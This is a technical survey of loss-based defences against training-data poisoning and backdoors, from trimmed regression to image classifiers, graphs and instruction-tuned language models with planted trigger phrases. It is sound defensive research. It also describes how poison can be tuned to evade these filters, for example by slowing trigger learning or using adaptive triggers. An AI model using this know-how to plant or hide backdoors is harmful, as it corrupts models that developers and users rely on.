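Suppose four clean points lie on the line y = 2x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker adds a fifth. The defender fits a line through the origin by least squares, which gives a slope of Σxy/Σx², then keeps four of the five points. If the poison is at (5, 0), the first slope is 60/55, or about 1.09. If it is at (20, 0), the first slope is 60/430, or about 0.14. The table shows each point's residual, its vertical distance from the fitted line.

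| Point | Residual with poison at (5, 0) | Residual with poison at (20, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.91 | 1.86 |
| (2, 4) | 1.82 | 3.72 |
| (3, 6) | 2.73 | 5.58 |
| (4, 8) | 3.64 | 7.44 |
| Poison | 5.45 | 2.79 |

In the first case the poison has the largest residual, so the defender drops it and the next slope is exactly 2. In the second, the poison has pulled the line so close to itself that its residual is smaller than those of three clean points. The defender drops (4, 8), and the slope falls to 0.07. The dropped point still has the largest residual, so the defender drops it again and the fit stops changing. The squared residuals of the kept points add up to about 54, although dropping the poison would have reduced that total to zero.

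For poison on the horizontal axis, the first round drops points closer than x = 7.5, while more distant ones survive. The loss alone is therefore unreliable for points with extreme inputs, which a simple distance filter would catch.

Starting from a random subset helps only a little here. If the defender begins with four random points, the procedure succeeds only when those four exclude the poison, which happens one time in five. Smaller subsets work better, because any single clean point gives a slope of 2. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a defence called Proda based on this principle. Proda fits a line to each of many small random subsets, gathers the points closest to each line, refits, and keeps the group with the smallest error.

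If a share p of the data is poisoned, a subset of k points is entirely clean with probability of about (1 − p)ᵏ. At 20% poison, Proda must draw 38 subsets of 6 points to be 99.999% sure that at least one is clean, or about 807,000 subsets of 50 points. A regression with d inputs requires at least d + 1 points per subset, so the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### TRIM

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted the alternating procedure to linear regression under poisoning attack and called it TRIM. TRIM starts from a random subset, and the defender has to supply the number of poisoned points. They tested it on predictions of loan interest rates, house prices and doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, with poisoning rates of up to 20%.

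Their strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by as much as 156. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every test. Older methods did much worse. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of one type of regression by 60, and RANSAC reduced it only to 4.7 times the original. Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, had more than three times the error of the undefended model. Reject On Negative Impact, which removes training points that harm the model, had 18% more error than the undefended model.

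TRIM also has a guarantee that holds for any poison. Suppose there are n clean points and 0.2n poisoned points, and the defender keeps n points. The defender could keep exactly the clean points, so the lowest possible trimmed loss is no higher than the clean model's loss on clean data. At least 0.8n of the kept points must be clean, because there are only 0.2n poisoned points. For regression without regularization, the average error on those clean points is therefore at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the clean model's error. The guarantee applies only to the exact minimum, which TRIM may not find, and it does not cover the clean points that the defender drops.

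The tests were also easier for TRIM than the second case in the example. Jagielski and colleagues scaled the data to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how extreme a poisoned input can be, and they did not design the attack to evade TRIM.

Wen and colleagues later built an attack that raised the error of undefended models to between 1.2 and 4 times the level the earlier attack reached, but TRIM still kept the error low at poisoning rates up to 20%. They warned that TRIM could in theory need exponentially many rounds, but Jagielski and colleagues never saw it take more than a few dozen.

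### From regression to neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi extended the procedure to neural networks under the name iterative trimmed loss minimization. They had noticed that networks classify clean training examples more accurately than corrupted ones, especially in the first epochs, whether the corruption is random label errors, systematic label errors or a backdoor attack. Their method trains a network, keeps the fraction α of examples with the smallest losses, and retrains on those examples from random parameters.

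The method provably converges for linear regression when α is below the true share of clean data and that share is high enough. Each round at least halves the distance to the correct parameters, until the distance reaches a limit set by the noise in the clean outputs. More data does not remove this remaining error.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can change the outputs y but not the inputs x. It also requires that every large subset of the inputs determines the parameters about equally well. The poison at (20, 0) violates this condition, because it alone contributes 400 of the 430 in Σx². A backdoor changes both the input and the label, so the theorem doesn't cover backdoors either.

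In their CIFAR-10 experiments with label errors, Shen and Sanghavi set α five percentage points below the true share of clean labels. The table shows test accuracy, and its last column gives the result for a network trained on only the correctly labelled images.

| Type of error | Clean labels | No filter | Trimmed loss | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
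| Systematic | 70% | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| Systematic | 90% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Random | 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Random | 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

Trimming works better when it is repeated. On a small sample of MNIST with 40% systematic errors, accuracy was 66.7% without a filter, 74.3% after one round of trimming and 85.0% after five. A filter that removed images far from their class centre reached 70.3%.

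### Random errors and chosen ones

Researchers who work on mislabelled data call the same rule small-loss selection. It relies on networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions. Shen and Sanghavi compared their trimming method with MentorNet, which learns how to select or weight training examples. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, trimming reached 86.1% accuracy. MentorNet reached 77.6% without trusted data and 88.7% with 5,000 clean examples, though these figures come from different networks.

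Random errors are easier to find than systematic ones, as a short calculation shows. Suppose 40% of the labels in each class are wrong, and the network has learned to recognise the classes but not to tell which labels are wrong. Its best prediction is then to give each label a probability equal to that label's frequency in the class. The usual classifier loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label.

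If all the mislabelled cars carry the label "aeroplane", the network gives "car" a probability of 0.6 and "aeroplane" 0.4. Correctly labelled cars then have a loss of 0.51 and mislabelled ones 0.92, a small gap that ordinary variation between images can easily hide. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong label has a probability of 0.044, and the mislabelled cars have a loss of 3.1, far above the 0.51 of the correctly labelled ones.

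A backdoor makes the wrong labels even easier to fit. The trigger distinguishes the poisoned images from the clean ones, so a network that has learned the trigger can predict the poisoned images' labels almost perfectly. The loss on those images then falls toward zero, while some clean images remain hard to fit. A high-loss filter can catch such poisoned images only before the network learns the trigger.

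Shen and Sanghavi's backdoor tests fit this account. They put 250 poisoned images into one class of CIFAR-10, selected the data over four rounds of brief training, then ran one round of full training. Across four attacks, the attack success rate fell from 96.3–98.1% to 0.1–1.3%, and clean accuracy barely changed. Without early stopping, the filter performed poorly. They set α at 0.98, so the filter discarded about 1,000 images, at least three-quarters of them clean.

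Loss filtering can miss targeted clean-label poisons even during training. Yang and colleagues found that the poisons responsible for the attack did not have unusually high losses for their class. Dropping the highest-loss examples removed more clean data than their gradient filter did and still left effective poisons behind.

### Choosing how much to keep

All these methods depend on α, the fraction of the data they keep. Setting it too high leaves poison in the training set, while setting it too low removes useful data. In Shen and Sanghavi's MNIST tests with 10% systematic errors, setting α 15 points too low reduced accuracy to 90.6%, below the 92.4% reached without filtering. With 70% random errors, the same mistake left only 15% of the data and reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 68.0%.

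Wen and colleagues recommend assuming a high poisoning rate when the true rate is unknown. In their house price data with 20% poison, the error was 0.10 without a defence. With the defence Proda, it was 0.005 when the defender assumed 20% poison and 0.075 when the defender assumed 10%. However, they appear to have measured the error on the points that each method kept, and discarding more of the worst-fitting points will nearly always lower the error measured this way.

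Müller and colleagues found that overestimating the amount of poison also increases the error on separate test data. Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of increasing estimates and records the training loss after each. While poison remains, each increase removes points with very large errors, and the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, the loss levels off, and iTrim uses the estimate at which this happens.

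The tests covered 26 datasets and seven kinds of regression model. The attack kept real inputs and moved their output values to the opposite end of the allowed range. The defender assumed at most 14% poison. iTrim consistently beat TRIM run with a fixed guess of 14% poison, especially when the true rate was much lower. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error across the seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51.

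The bend is sharp because this attack produces such large errors. An attacker who expected iTrim could use poisons with a range of smaller errors, which would probably make the bend less sharp. The attack tested was also easier to resist than the one Jagielski and colleagues used. Huber regression, which had failed badly in their tests, was hardly affected by this attack even without a filter.

Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing α by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Müller and colleagues object that the held-out data contains poison too. This matters less for random label errors, which lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the best model should still score highest. With a backdoor, the held-out poisons raise the score of a model that has learned the trigger, so cross-validation may favour a value of α that keeps the poison.

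Like any percentile threshold, a fixed α discards data even when there is no poison. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes training robots on recorded human corrections, deals with a similar problem by ignoring an example during a training step only if its loss is both among the highest in the batch and above a fixed value. A batch that the model fits well therefore keeps all its examples. The paper cautions that a large loss doesn't by itself show that the recorded action was wrong.

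Clean examples with high losses can be the most useful for training, because they include rare and difficult cases. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) studied adversarial training, where a model learns from deliberately perturbed inputs, and found that removing high-loss examples disproportionately harmed accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defender who trims heavily may therefore lose more accuracy than the number of discarded points suggests.

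### High-loss filtering of instruction data

Developers fine-tune language models on collections of instructions and answers, some of which come from users. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can plant a trigger phrase in such data. They added 100 dirty-label examples to about 5,000 training examples to make a 3-billion-parameter model treat any text mentioning "James Bond" as positive. On tasks not in the training data, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase.

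Their filter trains the model for two epochs, then removes the examples with the highest loss. Removing 6.3% of the data eliminated half the poison, which means roughly five in six of the discarded examples were clean. After retraining, the misclassification rate was 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.0% lower.

The result depends heavily on when the defender measures the loss. The table shows how much of the training data the defender must remove to eliminate half the poison.

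| Epochs before measuring loss | Data removed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, many clean examples have high losses too. After six epochs, the model has learned the poisoned examples, and the filter does no better than removing examples at random. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to tell when filtering would work best.

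Stopping training after two epochs reduced the misclassification rate to 21.4%, lower than filtering did, but left accuracy 4.5% below that of the fully trained model. Loss filtering was also well suited to this attack, because Wan and colleagues had chosen texts that clashed with their false labels. They did not report testing a filter on their clean-label version, which had a success rate of 55.6% with 100 examples.

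The filter has performed poorly in later tests on other attacks. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) applied it to an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest losses eliminated only 48% of the poison. The paper suggests that the model had already learned to refuse during its earlier safety training, so the poisoned refusals were easy to fit. But the test measured losses after six epochs, when the filter had also failed for Wan and colleagues, so the timing may partly explain the result.

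A defender can avoid the timing problem by measuring loss with a separate model that has never trained on the poison. This usually means computing perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. The method fails when the poison reads like ordinary text. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) tested it on poison designed to make a model reproduce copyrighted passages, and found that any threshold strict enough to remove most of the poison would also remove most of the clean text.

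Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found that poisoned examples can have lower losses than clean ones. Their poisoned training data also improves a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. In one task, tweets about AI always carried the label "negative". They measured losses after two epochs, as Wan and colleagues had done, and computed the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one. This probability would be 0.5 if the loss did not help separate the two. The results for the three tasks were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one.

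The likely reason is that these models had learned the trigger by the second epoch. Wan and colleagues' model had a misclassification rate of 21.4% at that stage, so it had hardly begun to learn the trigger. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing the examples with the lowest losses instead might work better against their attack, and other researchers have built filters on the assumption that a network learns poison first.

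## Removing points learned suspiciously fast: early low-loss filters

In a simple backdoor attack, every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same label, which gives the network an easy rule to learn. Clean images of cats differ in pose, colour and background, so the network needs many epochs to learn what they have in common. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, about ten images in every batch of 100 push the parameters in much the same direction, so the loss on poisoned images can fall almost to zero while many clean images still have high losses. Filters based on this idea flag images with unusually low loss early in training.

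### How quickly the loss on poison falls

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) recorded training losses under nine backdoor attacks, each at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. In all nine, average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. In six, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly in the clean-label attack with wavy stripes and in two attacks that manipulate the network's features. Loss on poisoned images fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. In a separate test with one attack, it fell faster at higher poisoning rates.

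Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid triggers that networks learn fast, because attacks with slowly learned triggers are less effective or need more poison.

In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement on another network. The loss usually fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the gap grew with more poison or stronger triggers. The exception was BadNets, which adds a small fixed patch to images. Its poisoned training images had no lower loss than clean ones, although the backdoor worked well on test images. They suggest that random cropping during training cut the patch out of some images. Li and colleagues trained their networks without such changes to the images, which may explain why BadNets was among their six fastest attacks.

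These results seem to contradict Shen and Sanghavi, who removed backdoor poison by discarding high-loss points early in training. Li and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only simple attacks like BadNets. The poisoning rate may matter more than the type of attack, since Shen and Sanghavi used 250 poisoned images and Li and colleagues used 5,000. A network takes longer to learn a trigger that appears in few training images. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate may not know whether to remove the points with the highest losses or the lowest.

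### Why removing the lowest losses is not enough

The simplest filter would train a model for a few epochs and remove the points with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. First, their loss curves show averages, and some poisoned images still have high losses. Some attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so an attack may still work if the filter misses a few. Second, many clean images also have low losses after about 20 epochs, so waiting longer to filter doesn't solve the problem.

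They tested the second point with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% of CIFAR-10 images were poison. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 89% on German traffic signs.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues widen the gap by changing what training minimises. For an example with loss ℓ, the new loss is

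sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ,

with γ set to 0.5. When ℓ is above γ, training lowers it as usual. When ℓ is below γ, the sign flips and training raises it, a step they call local gradient ascent. Clean examples end up hovering around 0.5, where the network gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. Poisoned examples drop so fast that they fall well below this level.

The gradient may explain why they stay there. The usual classifier loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the label, and its gradient with respect to the network's score for that label has size 1 − p. This is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01, so the reversed training hardly affects an example that the network already fits almost perfectly.

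With this change, the lowest-loss 1% consisted entirely of poison on all three datasets. But 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which leaves 4,500 of the 5,000 poisons in the training set. The full method therefore uses the isolated images to remove the backdoor from the network:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the modified loss.
2. Isolate the 1% of points with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs, to recover clean accuracy.
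4. Train for 20 more epochs at a very low learning rate, minimising the average loss on the other points minus the average loss on the isolated ones.

The last step, unlearning, raises the loss on the isolated images, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The other 4,500 poisons rely on the same link, so the defender can remove the backdoor without finding every poison.

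Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly higher than without a defence but below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. The defence was weakest against a composite attack, which builds its trigger by mixing ordinary image features and still succeeded 30% of the time.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after the defence, which isolated 1% of the data each time. Blend overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, Trojan uses a pattern designed to activate particular neurons, and Dynamic gives each image a different trigger.

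| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the Blend attack is harder to isolate and unlearn because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean images. They also argue that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

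### Unlearning compared with retraining

An ordinary filter would discard the isolated points and retrain. Li and colleagues tried this against BadNets with 10% of the training data poisoned. When they isolated 1% of the data, the retrained network still had a 100% attack success rate. When they isolated 20%, or 10,000 images, the rate fell to 11.21%, but at least half of the discarded images were clean. Unlearning with only 1% isolated reduced the attack success rate to 3.04%.

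Filtering by low early loss is therefore much better at finding a small, pure sample of poison than at finding all of it. Such a sample is enough for a defender who controls training, but not for a data seller, who needs to remove all the poison.

Later tests of the method had mixed results. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, used the published settings on a larger network, ResNet-18. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.2%, but an attack that slightly warps images succeeded 55.8% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Blend attack succeeded 99.99% of the time. Average clean accuracy fell by about five points on CIFAR-10 and ten on Tiny-ImageNet.

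Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* an average attack success rate of only 2.1% for the same defence on CIFAR-10. However, they searched for its best settings, which would be hard for a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

### Adaptive splitting

Gao, Bai and colleagues' own defence tries to keep the network from learning the trigger at all. It keeps a pool of examples that it considers clean and uses only their labels. The network still trains on the remaining images, but without labels, so it can learn from their content without learning what the trigger is supposed to mean. The pool grows in three stages:

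1. Start with ten trusted clean images per class. Every five epochs, expand the pool by ten images per class, choosing those with the lowest loss.
2. After 60 epochs, fill the pool with the half of the whole dataset that has the lowest loss.
3. After 90 epochs, also add clean images that the network finds difficult. To find them, copy the network, train the copy on the whole dataset with labels for one epoch, and choose the examples whose loss falls least.

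In the first two stages, low loss is a sign of clean data, because the network has not learned the trigger. By the end of the second stage, poison has high losses, but so do difficult clean images. The third stage separates them by how quickly the network can learn them. Its score is

ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ′),

where θ′ holds the parameters of the copy after its extra epoch. The loss on poison drops to almost zero in that epoch, while the loss on difficult clean images falls much less. For ℓ, the method uses symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted sum of −ln p and a term proportional to 1 − p.

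Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 1.1%, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.3%. In a test with more poison, leaving out the third stage reduced clean accuracy to about 80%.

The method depends on the trusted images. In tests of four attacks, up to three poisons among the 100 trusted images did little harm. With four poisons, two of the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. A defender without trusted CIFAR-10 images can start from 100 clean ImageNet photographs instead, which kept the success rates of the same four attacks at or below 3.5%.

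Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, with a trigger designed to make the loss on poisoned and clean examples fall at similar rates. It succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time with adaptive splitting. But they optimised the trigger on a separate clean network and suspect that its effect did not carry over to the defended one, so a better attack might succeed more often.

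### Progressive isolation

A small, pure sample of poison can also help a defender find the rest. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, start with the same modified loss as Anti-Backdoor Learning. They treat the lowest-loss 1% of points as poison and the highest-loss 20% as clean, then look for the network channels that best distinguish the two groups. A channel is one of the features that a network layer computes. Its score is

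(largest value among suspected poisons) − (μ + 3σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values on the suspected clean points. The method picks the highest-scoring channels in each layer, adds up every training point's values in them, and divides the totals into a high group and a low group. It adds the newly identified clean points to the clean sample and repeats the process eight times. A larger clean sample gives better estimates of μ and σ, which helps the method choose better channels.

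Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average detection rate was 99.95% and the false positive rate was 0.06%. With 2,500 poisoned images among 50,000, those rates would miss about one poisoned image and discard about 28 clean ones. The defender then trains on the clean group and unlearns the isolated points only while the network gives them the attacker's label. This harms clean accuracy less than raising the loss on those points indefinitely.

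The nine attacks included Adaptive-Patch, but at a poisoning rate of 5%, far above the 0.3% at which it had evaded filters based on learned features.

### Separating poison with trusted clean data

A defender can also use trusted data to disrupt the learning of clean examples. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, confusion training, which minimises a weighted sum of the loss on the suspect dataset and the loss on trusted clean images with random labels. The random labels stop the network from learning how normal image content relates to the labels, but they don't stop it from learning the trigger. The training points that the network still classifies according to their labels are therefore likely to be poison.

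The method needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images. Pan and colleagues found that it was sensitive to its settings and the poisoning rate. It also missed a clean-label attack whose trigger closely resembles the normal features of the target class.

ASSET, their alternative, needs clean images but not their labels. It minimises a loss on the clean reference set while maximising the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. Suppose the average loss is C on clean data and P on poison, and the poisoning rate is ε. If both parts have equal weight and the clean reference set is perfectly representative, the combined objective is

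C − [(1 − ε)C + εP] = ε(C − P).

Most of the clean loss cancels out, so training pushes the loss down on clean data and up on poison. ASSET then removes the points with high loss.

This formula also suggests why rare poison is a problem. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the useful difference C − P is multiplied by 0.001, so even a small mismatch between the reference set and the clean training data can overwhelm it. Pan and colleagues found that clean and poisoned points could then both end up with high losses. The same happened with poison that the network learned about as slowly as clean data.

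To solve this, they run one version of the procedure inside another. The inner one selects a small set of suspicious points, and the outer one maximises the loss only on those. If half of the suspicious points are poison, the multiplier rises from 0.001 to 0.5.

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors in 56 attack settings. ASSET was the only one to detect the clean-label attack that confusion training missed. It also works when a network first trains on unlabelled images or when a developer fine-tunes an existing network, with average detection rates 69.3% and 33.2% higher, respectively, than those of the best existing methods.

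### HARVEY

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, needs no trusted data. It trains a network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible, then uses that network to identify poison. It first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and treats the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspicious. It then trains a new network on the suspicious half and raises its loss on the rest. The new network's losses give a better split, and HARVEY repeats the process with a smaller, more heavily poisoned suspicious set. Results stabilised after about ten rounds.

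To split the data, HARVEY uses reverse cross-entropy, which for a single label is

A(1 − p),

where A is a constant and p is the probability that the network gives to the label. The threshold is A/2, so a point counts as poison if the network gives its label a probability above 50%.

Zhao and Wressnegger report that this loss separates poison better than −ln p does. However, both losses fall as p rises, so they rank a given network's training points in the same order, and any advantage in separating poison from clean data must come from the threshold. They set the threshold for −ln p at 5.0, which treats any point with a label probability above 0.7% as poison, so this version unsurprisingly discarded too much clean data.

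The final backdoored network also fits many clean images from the attacker's target class. HARVEY recovers some of them with the first-round network, which still distinguishes them from poison. It then trains a new network on all the data it classifies as clean.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, usually at a 10% poisoning rate, HARVEY detected 99.7% of the poison on average. The attack success rate was 0.85% and clean accuracy was almost unchanged, although about a third of the removed images were clean. The whole process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

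### Poison in graphs

Early loss is a less reliable sign of poisoning when training examples are connected, as in a citation graph, where each node is a paper linked to other papers. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so the loss on clean nodes near poisoned ones can also drop early. *MADE* (2024) reports that the usual isolation methods perform poorly on graphs. Its own method uses homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar.

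*LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reverse cross-entropy and chooses the early epoch at which the losses diverge most. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to the losses to separate poisoned nodes from clean ones. To remove the backdoor, it gives the suspected nodes random labels and raises the loss on the attacker's label. On clean graphs, Jin and colleagues report a near-zero false positive rate and almost the same accuracy as without the defence.

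### Slow triggers, easy images and clean datasets

Methods that start from the lowest-loss examples fail if the poison is not among them. In the BackdoorBench tests, Wu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 isolated images were poison. At 5%, none were, so the method unlearned 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place. The result at 10% is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker would have had to alter every image in the target class. This attack poisons only that class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10.

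An attacker might also deliberately slow the learning of the trigger, perhaps by adding correctly labelled trigger images, as Qi and colleagues did. Li and colleagues leave open how an attacker who doesn't control training could keep the loss on poisoned examples high.

Easy clean images cause more trouble when poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains only 50 poisoned images, so at least 450 of the 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates must be clean.

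If there is no poison, the method still isolates 1% of the data and raises the loss on it. This reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on the traffic signs and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. Progressive isolation assumes that the defender knows the dataset contains poison, and its clustering step always divides the data into two groups. HARVEY also begins by treating half the data as suspicious. On a clean dataset, its reference network would probably specialise in easy images, and the filter would discard many of them.

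## Comparing whole loss trajectories

A defender who filters by the loss at one point in training has to assume that poison is either hard or easy to learn. With trimmed loss, the defender assumes it is hard and removes the examples with the highest loss, while with Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defender assumes it is easy and isolates those with the lowest. Both methods have worked against some backdoors. The defender can avoid this assumption by recording every example's loss at each epoch and looking for trajectories that differ from clean ones in either direction.

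### Why poison can have high or low loss

Alex and colleagues plotted average loss trajectories for seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, one attack at a time. The triggers were a small chequered patch, a single pixel, random noise, a dimple pattern, wavy stripes, a change to the image's frequencies and the optimised pattern of the Narcissus attack. The network learned some poisons faster than clean images and others more slowly. Narcissus poison had a higher loss than clean images until epoch 10 and a lower one afterwards, so the result can depend on the epoch at which the defender compares losses.

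The same trigger can also make the loss on poisoned images either lower or higher than on clean ones. Gao and colleagues used a white square as the trigger for two kinds of backdoor. The loss on poisoned images was always lower when the trigger worked on any image, but often higher when it worked only on images from one source class. The second kind is harder to learn because the network has to recognise both the square and the source class.

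The effect of the poisoning rate has been only partly measured. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that the loss on poison falls faster when there is more of it. Alex and colleagues report that random-noise poison is harder to learn than clean images at low rates and easier at high rates, but they don't plot this reversal. The reversal would explain why Shen and Sanghavi's results conflict with Li and colleagues', but this is an inference, because no experiment described here varied only the rate between those two studies' settings.

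Training settings may matter too. Gao and colleagues also tested Narcissus at a 0.05% poisoning rate, the same as Alex and colleagues, but on a smaller network with batches of four images. They found that its loss stayed above the clean loss throughout 400 epochs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, studied how attacks differ in their effect on a network's internal features. They estimated the mutual information between the images and the last hidden layer's features, which is high if the features still distinguish individual images. When the trigger was a faint overlaid picture, the mutual information fell almost to zero for poisoned images, which suggests that the network kept the trigger and discarded the rest of the image. With the small patch used in BadNets, it stayed higher for poisoned images than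 for clean ones, apparently because the network kept both the patch and the original content.

They also scored how far the attacked class departed from clean classes during training. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets had the lowest score of six attacks, at 0.28, and an attack with an almost invisible frequency trigger had the highest, at 0.55. A clearly visible patch may therefore be one of the harder triggers to detect from training behaviour. The researchers already knew which images were poisoned, so they did not test a filter, and they measured mutual information rather than loss. But Wu and colleagues also found that BadNets was the exception to their low-loss pattern.

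### An example over five epochs

The distance between two loss trajectories is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The table compares three invented trajectories with a clean reference.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast poison | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
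| Slow poison | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Difficult clean image | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

At epoch 3, a high-loss filter would catch only the slow poison, and a low-loss filter would catch only the fast one. At epoch 5, the slow poison's loss looks ordinary. However, both poisons are far from the reference when their whole loss trajectories are compared.

The difficult clean image is even further away, so one reference trajectory is not enough. The defender needs examples of the different ways a network learns clean images.

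### BaDLoss

Alex and colleagues built this comparison into a filter called BaDLoss. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Include 250 trusted clean images in the training set and train a network for 30 epochs. After each epoch, record the loss of every example.
2. For each untrusted example, find the 50 closest of the 250 clean trajectories and average its distances to them.
3. Remove the 40% of examples with the highest averages and train a new network on the rest.

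The published formula averages the logarithms of the distances, which gives close matches more influence, while the pseudocode averages the distances themselves.

Using only the nearest 50 reference images protects a difficult clean image if the reference set contains enough similar ones. Rare images are at a disadvantage because, if fewer than 50 of the 250 reference images are of the same kind, some of the neighbours must be of other kinds. In a test on traffic signs, the filter removed 95.1% of the poison, but also 25.5% of the clean images in the most common tenth of classes and 52.5% in the rarest tenth. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number of reference images from every class.

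The method also depends on the reference images being clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that changed an image's features but left its label intact. It also cites a frequency-based detector that did worse than chance after a single poison entered its 100 reference images. BaDLoss may be less fragile, because one bad reference supplies at most one of the 50 distances. But if a defender picked 250 images at random from a dataset with 8% poison, about 20 would be poisoned.

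### Several attacks at once

Alex and colleagues then planted all seven attacks together in CIFAR-10, and six of them in the traffic signs. They poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic signs, with at most one trigger per image. The networks learned all the attacks, and their clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Combining attacks can also make an individual attack more effective. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel trigger succeeded only 1% of the time by itself but 93% of the time alongside the others.

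The table shows results after each defence, with attack success averaged over all the attacks. The causal defence trains one model to pick up the backdoor and a second to avoid what the first has learned.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Traffic signs clean accuracy | Traffic signs attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.76% | 81.12% | 97.09% | 89.24% |
| Activation clustering | 91.83% | 83.23% | 97.82% | 88.84% |
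| Spectral signatures | 90.82% | 46.36% | 96.56% | 80.79% |
| Low early loss | 90.73% | 63.87% | 97.13% | 86.20% |
| Causal defence | 70.84% | 15.06% | 71.98% | 9.66% |
| BaDLoss | 88.43% | 7.98% | 94.75% | 10.29% |

Across the eight defences other than BaDLoss, attack success averaged 63.44% on CIFAR-10 and 74.83% on the traffic signs. Alex and colleagues reported 64.48% and 84.28% in an earlier draft that compared only six defences. The frequency filter reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to chance in the draft but kept it at 91% in the final version, where the attacks still succeeded 75% of the time.

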